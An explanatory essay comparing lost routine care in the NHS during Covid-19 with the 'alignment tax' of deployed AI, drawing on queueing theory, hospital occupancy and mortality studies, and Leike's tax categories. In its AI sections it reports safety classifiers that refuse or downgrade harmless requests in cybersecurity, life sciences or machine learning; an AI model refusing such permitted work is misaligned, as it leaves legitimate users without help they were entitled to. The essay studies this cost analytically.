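# When an emergency takes shared capacity: lost routine care in the NHS and the alignment tax on deployed AI

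## Hospitals, AI services and the cost of diverting capacity

A hospital treats heart attacks, broken hips and cataracts with the same beds and staff. If an epidemic takes up a large share of them, people with unrelated conditions may wait longer, get worse care or get none. A company that runs AI models seems to be in a similar position. Its limited processors and researchers and its handful of models serve a great many people for unrelated purposes, and it uses some of this capacity to make the models safe. As a result, a programmer or a biologist who never asked for anything dangerous may get worse answers.

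Both cases involve collateral loss, in which a change made for one purpose reduces performance on other tasks. The English health service kept unusually good records of such losses during the Covid-19 pandemic. The evidence on AI is newer and more scattered, and it is an open question whether the hospital comparison applies to AI at all. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what is given up to make AI safe, a concept that partly overlaps with collateral loss.

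### How the NHS shares its beds

The National Health Service (NHS) is England's publicly funded health system. The Department of Health and Social Care sets its policy, and NHS England, a national body, leads it. Local organisations called trusts run hospitals, community services and mental health services. Most patients first see a general practitioner (GP), a family doctor who can refer them to a hospital.

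Hospital work is either emergency or elective. Elective care is planned treatment, and it includes necessary operations such as hip replacements and a good deal of cancer surgery. Because elective care is scheduled, a hospital under pressure can postpone it, which it can't do with emergency care such as stroke treatment.

In political debate, "the waiting list" usually means the referral-to-treatment list for England, which counts the cases referred for planned treatment and still waiting at the end of each month, according to Full Fact's *NHS waiting lists*. Cases outnumber people because some people need treatment for more than one thing. The Nuffield Trust's *NHS performance dashboard* puts the list at 7.2 million cases in February 2026. The NHS Constitution gives patients a right to start treatment within 18 weeks. Care can be good even when the list is long, provided everyone on it is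 treated quickly, so the length of the wait is probably a better guide for a patient than the size of the list. Neither measure includes people who were never referred.

On 17 March 2020 the chief executive of the NHS, Simon Stevens, and its chief operating officer, Amanda Pritchard, wrote to every trust. Their letter, *Important and urgent* (NHS England, 2020), set out a plan to free at least 30,000 of the country's 100,000 general and acute beds. They expected to free 12,000 to 15,000 by postponing non-urgent elective operations for at least three months, starting by 15 April. Discharging patients who were fit to leave, or who had stayed more than three weeks, might free up to 15,000 more. Independent hospitals, community hospitals and similar places could add up to 10,000.

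The emergency took staff as well as beds. Stevens and Pritchard wanted every clinician who saw patients to have refresher training within a fortnight, and they planned to bring nurses in desk jobs back to the wards. The heads of the medical profession had already told doctors to expect work outside their own specialisms. The emergency also took some of the capacity for overseeing ordinary care. The two executives cancelled all routine inspections by the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals and care homes, while stressing how much they needed daily data on the virus.

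Under the plan, only patients waiting for non-urgent operations were meant to lose out. Emergency admissions, cancer treatment and other urgent care were to "continue unaffected", so any loss to those patients would have been unintended.

The number of beds available for Covid-19 patients rose from 12,600 on 17 March to 53,700 on 12 April, according to *Readying the NHS and adult social care in England for COVID-19* (2020) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Covid-19 patients never filled more than 29% of them, though in critical care the share reached about half. The NHS had planned for a reasonable worst case that did not occur. The low occupancy helped other patients less than it might seem, because they could not use a bed held in reserve even when it was empty.

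Some of the new capacity was not taken from other patients. By the end of April the NHS had deployed an extra 18,200 staff, including 8,000 retired or former employees and 7,000 nursing and midwifery students, and few of them had left another ward short-staffed. The deal that gave the NHS access to up to 8,000 beds in independent hospitals also took little capacity from other patients, at least within the NHS. In *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* (2026), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, summed up the whole effort as "we coped, but only just", and said that patients without Covid-19 suffered greatly.

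### How a company builds and runs an AI service

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are used in chatbots and coding assistants. A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together determine what text it produces from a given input. No parameter is reserved for a single subject such as French or chemistry. Most abilities depend on many parameters and share them with many other abilities.

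Developers build such systems in stages that often overlap (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They first collect and clean a vast number of examples from the internet. Some of the cleaning is already safety work, such as removing text that contains dangerous knowledge. In the next stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters after each batch of predictions. This takes a lot of computing power, usually called "compute".

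A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions or following instructions. Developers change how it behaves through further training, called fine-tuning. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described the usual sequence in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Staff gather prompts and have people write good answers to them, and the model trains on those answers. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, then uses its scores to train the first model further. Human evaluators check the result. Each step usually needs several attempts.

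Fine-tuning makes a model both more useful and safer, often in the same run and with the same data. This complicates the analysis that follows, because nobody can remove the "safety part" of a finished model and look at what remains.

After release, the model uses computing power to answer requests. This is called inference compute, and unlike training compute, it grows with every request. Collateral loss depends on whether a company diverts this compute or changes the model's parameters. The company can move processors away from users in the morning and return them in the evening, but a change to the parameters affects every user of that version until the company trains or releases another.

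Many companies add further safeguards around the finished model. One is a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and flags those it rates as risky. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They also check whatever enters the model with the request, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger one.

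When a classifier flags a request to Opus 5.5, the service may send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Requests flagged as offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, an older model, and sensitive questions in virology or toxicology go to Opus 5. The service blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without sending them to another model. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice when the model changes, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until they switch back.

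Outside developers who build products on Claude have to turn on fallback themselves. Otherwise, a flagged request returns only a refusal. *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, warns that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences or machine learning can also trigger the classifiers. These false positives leave the person who sent the request worse off, even though there was no harm to prevent.

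### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what its developers or users want. The idea that alignment takes extra resources is older than the term "alignment tax". In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, published *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) He compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one that takes every shortcut and one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky argued that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

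His reasons came from ordinary engineering. A careful team has to build extra parts for monitoring, test for longer and turn down quick solutions whose workings it can't inspect. He wrote that most of what a rocket costs goes into keeping it from exploding. This is an argument by analogy, and there was no aligned AGI project to time, but it expressed the alignment tax in calendar months.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, applied the idea to ability rather than time. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited Yudkowsky with the notion. Christiano imagined choosing between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and a more competent one. The tax was the gap in competence between them, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". A few months later, Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating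 beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* defined the term more broadly as "extra technical cost for safety".

EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises two ways Christiano saw to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can find the will to accept it, perhaps by agreeing that everyone will. Or researchers can reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, but with a maximal tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the only choices are an unaligned AI or none.

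"Alignment tax" still has no single definition. Wiktionary defines it as a reduction in a system's capabilities, while the LessWrong entry also includes developers' time and extra compute. People using different definitions can therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether a safety measure has an alignment tax.

Leike clears up most of this by splitting the tax into three kinds. One is a performance tax, a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. If the pretrained model scores $Z$ on capability $X$ and the aligned model scores $Z' < Z$, there is a performance tax on $X$. Leike also suggests measuring it by the extra inference compute the aligned model needs to get back to $Z$. The tax is defined per capability, so a model can be far better overall after fine-tuning and still have a performance tax on translation, for example. The tax is negative when alignment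 training improves a score.

A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers, compute and payment for the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned from GPT-3 to follow instructions, this tax was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and making it aligned enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but he thought OpenAI could get a pretty good model in three months with the tools already in place. This third tax is the closest to Yudkowsky's original idea, and Leike credits its framing to the researcher Richard Ngo.

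### Three causes of collateral loss

Leike classified alignment taxes by the burden they place on the developer, which suited his question of whether companies in a competitive market would adopt alignment techniques. A user whose work has got worse wants to know why, and the performance tax category groups causes that call for different remedies. Leike included a drop in test scores after fine-tuning, where the model has lost an ability. He also included the cautious safeguards on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes but may have left the model's abilities intact.

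Capacity diversion means moving a limited shared resource, such as beds, staff or computing power, from ordinary work to a priority task. When a restaurant kitchen takes on a wedding party, its cooks are as skilled as before, but fewer are available to cook for the regular tables. In an AI company, diversion is tied most closely to the development tax, because safety work uses researchers and processors that could be doing other work. It can also produce a time-to-deployment tax if the same people would otherwise be preparing a release, or a performance tax if users' requests get less inference compute or nobody has time to improve the model's ability in chemistry.

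A development tax does not prove that capacity was diverted, though. A company that hires new people and buys new processors for safety work pays the full tax, but its other projects may lose nothing. The retired nurses who came back in April 2020 likewise added capacity.

Interference occurs when training a model in one ability changes parameters that another ability also uses, and damages that other ability. A tennis player who takes up squash, which rewards a flick of the wrist, may find after a few months that her tennis forehand has got worse. She may be practising tennis as much as before, so more court time would not directly fix the problem. In a language model, interference shows up as a performance tax. Repairing it takes further training and testing, which adds to the development tax and can delay the release.

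Restriction is a deliberate rule that blocks or downgrades some requests despite there being capacity to answer them. For example, a pharmacist may limit each customer to two packets of painkillers even with plenty more on the shelf. Refusals and fallbacks are restrictions, and they impose a performance tax on people with harmless requests. Building and tuning the classifiers adds a development tax and may cause a delay. Restriction is the easiest of the three to undo, at least technically, because the company can change the rule without retraining the main model.

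Real cases can mix these causes. Classifiers that check every request use some compute, so a restriction can also divert a little capacity. The link is more direct in Anthropic's fallback system. If the substitute model is overloaded when a flagged request arrives, the request does not wait, and the developer gets the refusal instead of the substitute's weaker answer.

Hospitals postponed operations in April 2020 while beds stood empty. Under the definitions above this was diversion, because the NHS had moved the beds to another task, and an operation needs an anaesthetist and a theatre as well as a bed. The case is awkward because a patient who knew a bed was free might call the postponement a restriction. How much other users lose from this kind of diversion depends heavily on how busy the service already was.

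## Theory: why a nearly full service fails its other users

### Why waiting grows faster than load

Suppose a walk-in clinic has one doctor, who sees patients in the order they arrive. Patients turn up at random, and a consultation takes ten minutes on average, though some take much longer. If the doctor is busy 85% of the time, the average patient waits nearly an hour. If the workload rises by about 12%, so that the doctor is busy 95% of the time, the average wait more than triples, to over three hours.

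This follows from two facts about the clinic. Call the doctor's utilisation $u$, and measure time in average consultations, so that a wait of 2 means twenty minutes. First, a newcomer has to wait for everyone already in the clinic, and each of them takes one unit on average. (This includes the patient who is with the doctor. In this simplest model, the time a consultation has already lasted tells you nothing about how much longer it will go on.) The average wait $W$ therefore equals the average number of people in the clinic. Second, that number equals the rate at which people arrive multiplied by how long each of them stays. Patients arrive at a rate of $u$ per unit of time, and each spends $W$ in the waiting room and 1 with the doctor. So

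$$W = u(W + 1), \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad W = \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

The wait is about 5.7 consultations at 85% utilisation and 19 at 95%. The denominator, $1-u$, is the share of time the doctor is free. As that share approaches zero, the wait grows without limit.

Suppose an emergency takes up a tenth of the doctor's attention, so that every consultation lasts a ninth longer. If the doctor was busy half the time before, the average wait goes from ten minutes to fourteen, and few patients will notice. If the doctor was busy 85% of the time, the wait goes from 57 minutes to more than three hours. A doctor who was already busy more than 90% of the time can't keep up, and the queue grows for as long as the emergency lasts.

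The losses are even more uneven if some patients can jump the queue. In the clinic at 95% utilisation, suppose priority patients account for 50 of those 95 percentage points. If the doctor always finishes the current consultation and then calls a priority patient first, the average wait is 19 minutes for priority patients and more than six hours for everyone else. The average over all patients is the same as before, so a manager who looks only at that figure would not notice the change.

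### Spare capacity and the size of the pool

High utilisation causes queues when arrivals or consultation lengths vary. Patients arrive in bunches and some consultations run long, and the doctor can't save up the idle minutes of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. If one patient came exactly every ten minutes and each consultation took exactly ten minutes, the doctor could work without a break and nobody would wait. Making every consultation the same length, while patients still arrive at random, would halve the average wait. Hospitals can reduce some of the variation by scheduling elective care.

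The same variation causes much shorter waits in a large pool of servers. When a hundred busy doctors share one queue, one of them finishes a consultation about every six seconds, so a single difficult case delays almost nobody. The table gives the average wait, measured in consultation lengths, for pools of different sizes.

| Utilisation | 1 doctor | 10 doctors | 100 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.7 | 0.35 | under 0.01 |
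| 95% | 19 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.6 | 0.9 |

Patients wait less for a pool of a hundred doctors who are busy 99% of the time than for one doctor who is busy half the time. Waits still climb steeply in a large pool, but only when it is closer to full. The same is true of an AI company's processors if any of them can take any request.

The advantage disappears if the servers can't take each other's customers, and this happened in England in the spring of 2020. Mateen, Wilde and colleagues (2021) examined daily bed returns from 27 March to 5 June in *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England*. Nationally, patients never filled more than 72% of general and acute beds, or more than 62% of beds suitable for mechanical ventilation. Yet 23 of the 125 trusts ran out of ventilator beds on at least one day, even counting the extra ones they had set up for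 the emergency. Only three of the 42 local partnerships of neighbouring trusts were ever completely full, and most of the trusts that ran out had a neighbour with room.

### Deaths on crowded wards

Unlike the clinic, a hospital has to admit emergency patients however full it is, so some of the pressure falls on the quality of care instead of the length of the queue. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) describes how hospitals absorb this pressure at first. They plan for an average occupancy of about 85 to 90%, which leaves some beds for busy days. Managers can pay for overtime, hire agency nurses or cancel planned operations at short notice. Doctors and nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first. Once these reserves run out, staff cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress makes them more likely to make mistakes. If this account is right, deaths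 should stay level as a ward fills up, then rise once occupancy passes some tipping point.

Kuntz and colleagues tested this on German discharge records from 2004 and 2005, which show each patient's department as well as the hospital. Their sample had 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions, such as stroke, heart attack or pneumonia, in 256 departments of 83 hospitals. They followed each patient for up to seven days after the day of admission. For each day, they related the patient's chance of dying to the highest occupancy the department had reached so far during the stay. They then fitted a line with one bend and estimated where the bend fell.

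The tipping point was 92.5% occupancy (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Below it, occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths, and above it the risk rose steeply. About 17% of the patients experienced occupancy above this level, which accounted for one in seven of their deaths. That comes to 78 deaths out of 4,247 in the whole sample, or one in 55, which is the more relevant ratio for deciding how many beds a country needs.

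Kuntz and colleagues corrected for early discharges in two different ways and got almost the same tipping point. The correction matters because doctors on a crowded ward may send the healthier patients home early, leaving sicker ones who are more likely to die anyway. The study had no daily staffing figures, so it could do less to correct for staffing. The harm may have come from too few nurses per patient, in which case a ward with the same occupancy and more staff might have been safe.

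The 92.5% is measured against each department's busiest night, which the researchers treated as full capacity because no reliable bed counts existed for individual departments. A department at 92.5% was therefore close to its own record, but may not have had 7.5% of its beds free.

They estimate that if hospitals in the same area had shared their beds, fewer patients would have passed the tipping point and about a third of the 78 deaths would not have happened. This estimate fits the arithmetic above, but it leaves out the cost and risk of moving patients.

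Sharma, Moffa and colleagues at the University of Basel doubted that one threshold could suit every hospital. In *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* (2022), they analysed 1.15 million stays at 102 Swiss general hospitals. Their method also allowed for feedback that the German study had ignored, in which crowding today affects tomorrow's admissions and discharges, which in turn affect both crowding and deaths. Each extra day of high occupancy raised a patient's odds of dying within 14 days by about 2%.

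Niggli emphasised in *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality*, the university's news report on the study, that smaller hospitals reach their limit much earlier. The thresholds ran from 42.1% occupancy at one small hospital to 95.9% at a university hospital. It makes sense that small hospitals would need more slack, since their daily occupancy could swing between 1.7% and 100% within a year, according to *Variation of Daily Care Demand in Swiss General Hospitals*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers.

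But the thresholds are low partly because Sharma and colleagues counted occupancy as high on roughly the busiest 15% of days at each hospital. A hospital that is usually half empty therefore gets a low threshold, whether or not its patients are in danger at that level. The researchers tried other cut-offs and found that this one fitted best across all the hospitals together, but that does not show that 42% occupancy is dangerous at the smallest. The 2% estimate is better supported than the claim about small hospitals.

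### When the emergency patients suffer too

Evidence from intensive care makes it doubtful that diverting capacity protects even the patients who receive it. *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* (Wilde, Mellan and colleagues, 2021) covers 7,133 Covid-19 patients whom 89 English trusts admitted to intensive care between 2 April and 1 December 2020, a period that includes most of the first wave, the quiet summer and the start of the second wave. Of these patients, 37% died.

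Patients who arrived when more than 85% of ventilator beds were full had 23% higher odds of dying than those who arrived at 45 to 85% occupancy, after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and existing illnesses. Those who arrived when occupancy was below 45% had 17% lower odds. For a 70-year-old man with no existing illnesses, being admitted at a very busy time instead of a very quiet one carried as much extra risk as being over a decade older.

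The risk seemed to rise steadily with occupancy, and Wilde and colleagues found no tipping point. If crowding is the cause, a hospital that waits until 85 or 92% occupancy to act has already put some patients at greater risk.

Whether crowding is the cause remains uncertain. Treatment improved during 2020 while intensive-care units were emptying, which could produce the same pattern, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for the week of admission. They had no measurements of how ill each patient was on arrival, so differences in severity could also explain the result. That is less likely because the national intensive-care audit found no significant change in average severity over the period. Staffing is a good candidate here too. Hospitals ran many of the new beds with staff from other specialties, and at the peak of the first wave about three times as many staff as usual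 were absent.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Case fatality inequalities of critically ill COVID-19 patients* covers 14,513 intensive-care patients in France in the spring of 2020. It reports more deaths than expected in regions where Covid-19 patients had filled at least 75% of intensive-care beds for more than ten days. Smaller studies in Australia and Wales, which Wilde and colleagues cite, found no link between occupancy and deaths. The loss to priority patients is plausible and perhaps likely, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that capacity was short.

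### What managers measure

Other users can also lose out in a service with spare capacity if the people who run it have a reason to neglect them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains when this happens. Its main example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity, creative thinking or the ability to express an idea, which the school also wants. A teacher with limited hours will spend more of them on basic skills and fewer on the rest.

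How far the school should go with such a reward depends on how the two tasks interact. Let $B_1$ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ the value of a little more on everything else. Let $C_{12}$ stand for how much harder the teacher finds the second task after doing more of the first, and $C_{22}$ for how quickly the second task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If the school can measure basic skills perfectly and the rest not at all, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

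$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

When the tasks compete for the teacher's energy, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the school should pay less for the measured work than it is worth. In the extreme case, the teacher doesn't care which task an hour goes to, and even a small bonus draws every hour into test preparation. If the school needs both kinds of teaching, a fixed salary is then best, assuming teachers do some work willingly without a bonus. When the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative, and a strong reward for the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

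The English NHS's target for waiting times was close to an experiment on the multitask argument. In 2000 the government announced a maximum wait for planned hospital admission, starting at 18 months and falling in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the target could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who studied gaming in the NHS, called the regime "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet factory targets. If the multitask argument is right, emergency patients and the quality of care should have suffered.

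Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for this damage by comparing England with Scotland, which had not adopted the regime. Each result is the change in England after 2000 minus the change in Scotland. The average wait fell by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. Hospitals admitted 11% more elective patients with no detectable drop in emergency admissions, and they did not shorten elective stays to free up beds. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points for heart attack patients. Propper and colleagues report that a similar comparison with Wales, in Besley, Bevan and Burchardi's *Naming & Shaming* (2009), also showed shorter waits under the English targets.

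This is good evidence against the simple prediction that effort on a target must take away from everything else. It is weaker evidence against the formula, which allows for tasks that don't compete. Propper and colleagues offer several reasons why the tasks might not have competed here. Almost everyone agreed that the waits were too long, so staff may have willingly put in extra effort. The government announced the targets years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise. The NHS also received more money in the same period. The results held after adjusting for resources, but reorganising is easier when budgets are growing, and in an emergency hospitals have neither advance notice nor spare resources.

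Hospitals also showed some signs of the expected behaviour. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer under the targets, as they would if hospitals were prioritising people close to the limit. Urgent cases also became slightly less likely to be admitted within a fortnight, compared with Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy, so the targets may not be the cause.

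The clearest signs were in the waiting lists. When the share of a hospital's patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, the hospital suspended about 2% more patients from the list and removed about 2.5% more. Suspension stopped the count of a patient's official waiting time, and removed patients were no longer counted. Propper and colleagues thought this was probably harmless tidying of the lists, since death rates had not risen.

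Later records are more worrying. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of English hospital data from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically in those years, but the total time patients spent waiting for hospital care did not. Patients with short official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before the hospital put them on the list. The comparison with Scotland measured quality mainly by death rates among treated patients. Those rates would probably not show this kind of loss, and they could not show what happened to patients who left the list untreated.

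## Deaths among NHS patients who did not have Covid-19

From March 2020 to February 2021, roughly 229,000 people with no recorded Covid-19 infection died in a general hospital in England or within 30 days of leaving one, according to NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2021). Most of them would have died in an ordinary year too. *The Hidden Toll of the Pandemic* (Fetzer, Rauh and Schreiner, 2024) estimates that 3,058 would not have, and finds that more patients without Covid-19 died at trusts that were treating more people with it.

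### How the NHS predicts deaths

The three economists used an existing NHS model, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI), which compares the number of patients who die at each trust with the number expected to die, given who the patients were. NHS Digital, then the health service's data agency, published it every month to help trusts and regulators find hospitals with unusually many deaths. The agency called it a "smoke alarm" because a high figure is a reason to investigate but may have nothing to do with poor care.

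The calculation, which NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* sets out in detail, starts by sorting hospital stays into about 140 groups by diagnosis. For each group, NHS Digital fits a logistic regression to three years of records:

$$\text{risk of death} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is a total of points for the patient's age, sex and other serious illnesses, for whether the admission was planned or an emergency, and for the year of discharge. The formula turns this total into a probability of death. NHS Digital adds up these risks for all the patients a trust discharged in the latest twelve months to get the trust's expected deaths. Three patients with risks of 2%, 10% and 30% add 0.42 to that number.

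The model uses no information about the hospital itself. Two patients with the same recorded details get the same predicted risk, even if one was on a quiet ward and the other on an overwhelmed one. If overwhelmed wards lead to extra deaths, those deaths should appear in the forecast error, the number of actual deaths minus the number expected, which Fetzer and colleagues call excess mortality. Before the pandemic, the errors for all the trusts added up to about zero.

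NHS Digital removed Covid-19 cases from the SHMI because it had not designed the indicator for a pandemic. NHS Digital excludes a patient's whole stay if any part of it has a Covid-19 diagnosis or if the death certificate mentions Covid-19 anywhere. Hospitals tested patients on admission and during their stay, although testing was less common and less reliable in March and April 2020. The number of stays that NHS Digital removed at each trust matches the trust's Covid-19 admissions almost one for one.

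### The national total

NHS Digital publishes the SHMI only as twelve-month totals. The researchers asked for monthly figures, including through a Freedom of Information request, but in the end they worked them out from the totals. When the twelve-month window moves on from December 2020 to January 2021, January 2021 enters the total and January 2020 drops out. If $X_{p,t}$ stands for the excess deaths at trust $p$ in month $t$, the trust's published excess therefore changes by

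$$X_{p,t} - X_{p,t-12}.$$

Excess deaths averaged about zero before the pandemic, so on average this change equals the excess in the new month.

Monthly excess deaths among NHS patients in England who did not have Covid-19 jumped to between 420 and 550 in each of the first three months of the pandemic, and mostly stayed above zero after that. The total for the year was 3,058 (90% confidence interval 2,572 to 3,543). In the same period, 127,475 people died with Covid-19 mentioned on the death certificate, so there was one excess death for every 42 of these deaths. The ratio is one to 36 if Covid-19 deaths include only those within 28 days of a positive test.

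The 3,058 extra deaths are about 1.3% of the 229,000 deaths in the SHMI data. An increase that small would rarely trigger a warning at any single trust. NHS Digital found more deaths than expected at 12 of the 123 trusts that year, and fewer than expected at 13.

The total is open to doubt because of how the SHMI model calculates expected deaths. The model is a logistic regression with a separate term for each year, which NHS Digital included because survival tends to improve over time. It is fitted to three years of records, including the year under examination. In such a regression, the expected deaths for each year add up exactly to the deaths that happened. If care gets worse at every trust at once, the year term rises and so do the expected deaths. A trust's excess therefore measures how it did compared with other trusts in the same year, and the national total should be close to zero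 whatever happened.

Fetzer and colleagues argue that the model was fitted mostly to records from before the pandemic, so it predicts how many patients would die under normal conditions. That is fair for most of the model, but not for the year term. In their summary statistics, which cover the year before the pandemic and its first year, the twelve-month totals average 2,187 expected deaths per trust and 2,187 observed. If an excess had built up to 3,058 by February 2021, the observed average should have exceeded the expected one by about seven or eight deaths.

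They list the year term among the model's variables but do not discuss this problem. The true number could be higher than 3,058 if the year term absorbed part of a national rise, or lower if the way they separated the months created the total. OHID, the government office that tracks excess deaths in the whole population, left the worst-hit months of the pandemic out of its baseline when it revised its method.

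The total has also changed once. Fetzer and Rauh (2022), in *Pandemic Pressures and Public Health Care*, put it at 4,003, or at least one for every 30 Covid-19 deaths. An earlier version of *The Hidden Toll of the Pandemic* repeated those figures and described the deaths as preventable. The 2024 version, published in the *Journal of Health Economics* after comments from three reviewers, gives the lower total and uses only the term "excess deaths".

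Neither paper explains the change. The count of Covid-19 deaths in the comparison barely moved, so the new ratio comes almost entirely from the 945 deaths that are no longer counted. In 2024 the researchers corrected the 2022 formulas, which had put thirteen months into a twelve-month total. This correction probably isn't the reason, at least if they got the total by adding up the monthly changes, because the difference between one published total and the next is the same however the months are labelled.

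### Deaths at trusts with more Covid-19 patients

The second main result compares trusts with one another, and a rise that all trusts share can't distort it. Fetzer and colleagues estimated

$$X_{p,t} = \alpha_p + \nu_t + \beta\,C_{p,t} + \gamma\,X_{p,t-12} + \varepsilon_{p,t}.$$

$C_{p,t}$ is the trust's Covid-19 load that month, and $\beta$ is the number of excess deaths associated with one more Covid-19 patient. The constant $\alpha_p$ removes lasting differences between trusts, such as a poorer local population, and $\nu_t$ removes whatever affected every trust in the same month, such as a national lockdown. The term with $\gamma$ adjusts for the trust's excess a year earlier, which the subtraction above left in the data, and $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is the unexplained remainder. In effect, the regression tests whether a trust had more excess deaths in months when its Covid-19 load was unusually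 high for that trust and that month.

The table shows the excess deaths in a month associated with 100 more patients on each of three measures of the load. Each range covers five versions of the regression with different adjustments.

| 100 more Covid-19 patients, counted as | Main estimates | Adjusting for local infections | Leaving out March and April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New admissions | 1.3 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
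| Patients in hospital | 4.4 to 6.6 | 3.9 to 6.2 | 5.2 to 6.2 |
| Patients on ventilators | 19 to 30 | 19 to 29 | 31 to 34 |

The rows overlap, since a patient on a ventilator is also an inpatient and was once a new admission, so adding them together would count some patients more than once. The numbers grow down the table, as one would expect, because a new admission may go home within days, while ventilated patients need the most staff and equipment. The statistical uncertainty is wider than the ranges shown. One typical estimate, 6.4 deaths per 100 inpatients, has a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 10.1.

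An imaginary trust of average size has 2,187 expected deaths a year, or about 182 a month. In January 2021 it has 150 more Covid-19 inpatients than its own average and the national pattern would suggest. At 4.4 to 6.6 deaths per 100 extra Covid-19 inpatients, the regression predicts 6.6 to 9.9 extra deaths among its other patients, an increase of about 4 to 5%.

Suppose the trust's published excess was 13 deaths for the twelve months to December 2020 and 21 for the twelve months to January 2021. The difference, 8, is the estimate for January 2021 and fits the prediction, but it is correct only if deaths in January 2020 matched the expected number. If five fewer patients than expected died in January 2020, the excess in January 2021 was 3.

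The managers of this trust would have been unlikely to notice an effect of this size, because chance alone typically moves a monthly count of about 182 deaths up or down by 13 or 14. The study could detect the effect only because it pooled data from about 120 trusts over twelve months.

The effect was strongest at the trusts with the heaviest Covid-19 loads. This fits the tipping point that Kuntz and colleagues found in Germany, although the English study grouped trusts by Covid-19 load and did not measure how full their wards were.

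New admissions and ventilated patients showed a link with excess deaths in both papers, but the result for inpatients is less secure. In 2022, Fetzer and Rauh found no clear link between the number of Covid-19 inpatients and excess deaths, using the same source of data but a longer period and the logarithm of the number of patients. With a logarithm, a rise from 5 patients to 10 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. If the harm comes from crowding, the second rise should do far more damage, so the plain count used in 2024 is probably the better choice, though a result that depends on this choice deserves some caution.

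Covid-19 also reduced capacity by making staff ill. Fetzer and Rauh found that staff absences rose with a trust's Covid-19 admissions, even after adjusting for infections in the surrounding area. The rise was nearly three times as steep for nurses as for doctors, and absences among managers showed no clear change. The estimates above therefore combine the effects of diverting capacity and losing it, and the data can't fully separate the two. The link between admissions and excess deaths was weaker at trusts where more staff were vaccinated, which Fetzer and Rauh took as evidence that absences caused some of the deaths. But their vaccination figures date from October 2021, months after most of the deaths, and trusts with high uptake may have differed in other ways.

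### Which patients fared worst

Most of the 142 diagnosis groups are too small to analyse trust by trust, so Fetzer and colleagues looked at 14 common ones. Deaths rose most steeply with Covid-19 load for conditions that need emergency treatment, such as hip fractures, heart attacks and bleeding in the stomach or gut. Deaths also rose for lung cancer, chronic lung disease and lung inflammation caused by inhaling food or vomit. When the researchers left out March and April 2020, the effects were particularly large for heart attacks and sepsis.

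They suggest two mechanisms. Emergency patients may have received slower or worse care, and patients with lung disease may have needed the same specialists as the Covid-19 patients. Some of the patients with lung disease may also have had undetected Covid-19, but this is a less plausible explanation for deaths among patients with broken hips.

If these estimates are right, the losses reached emergency and cancer patients, whom the NHS's plan of March 2020 was supposed to protect.

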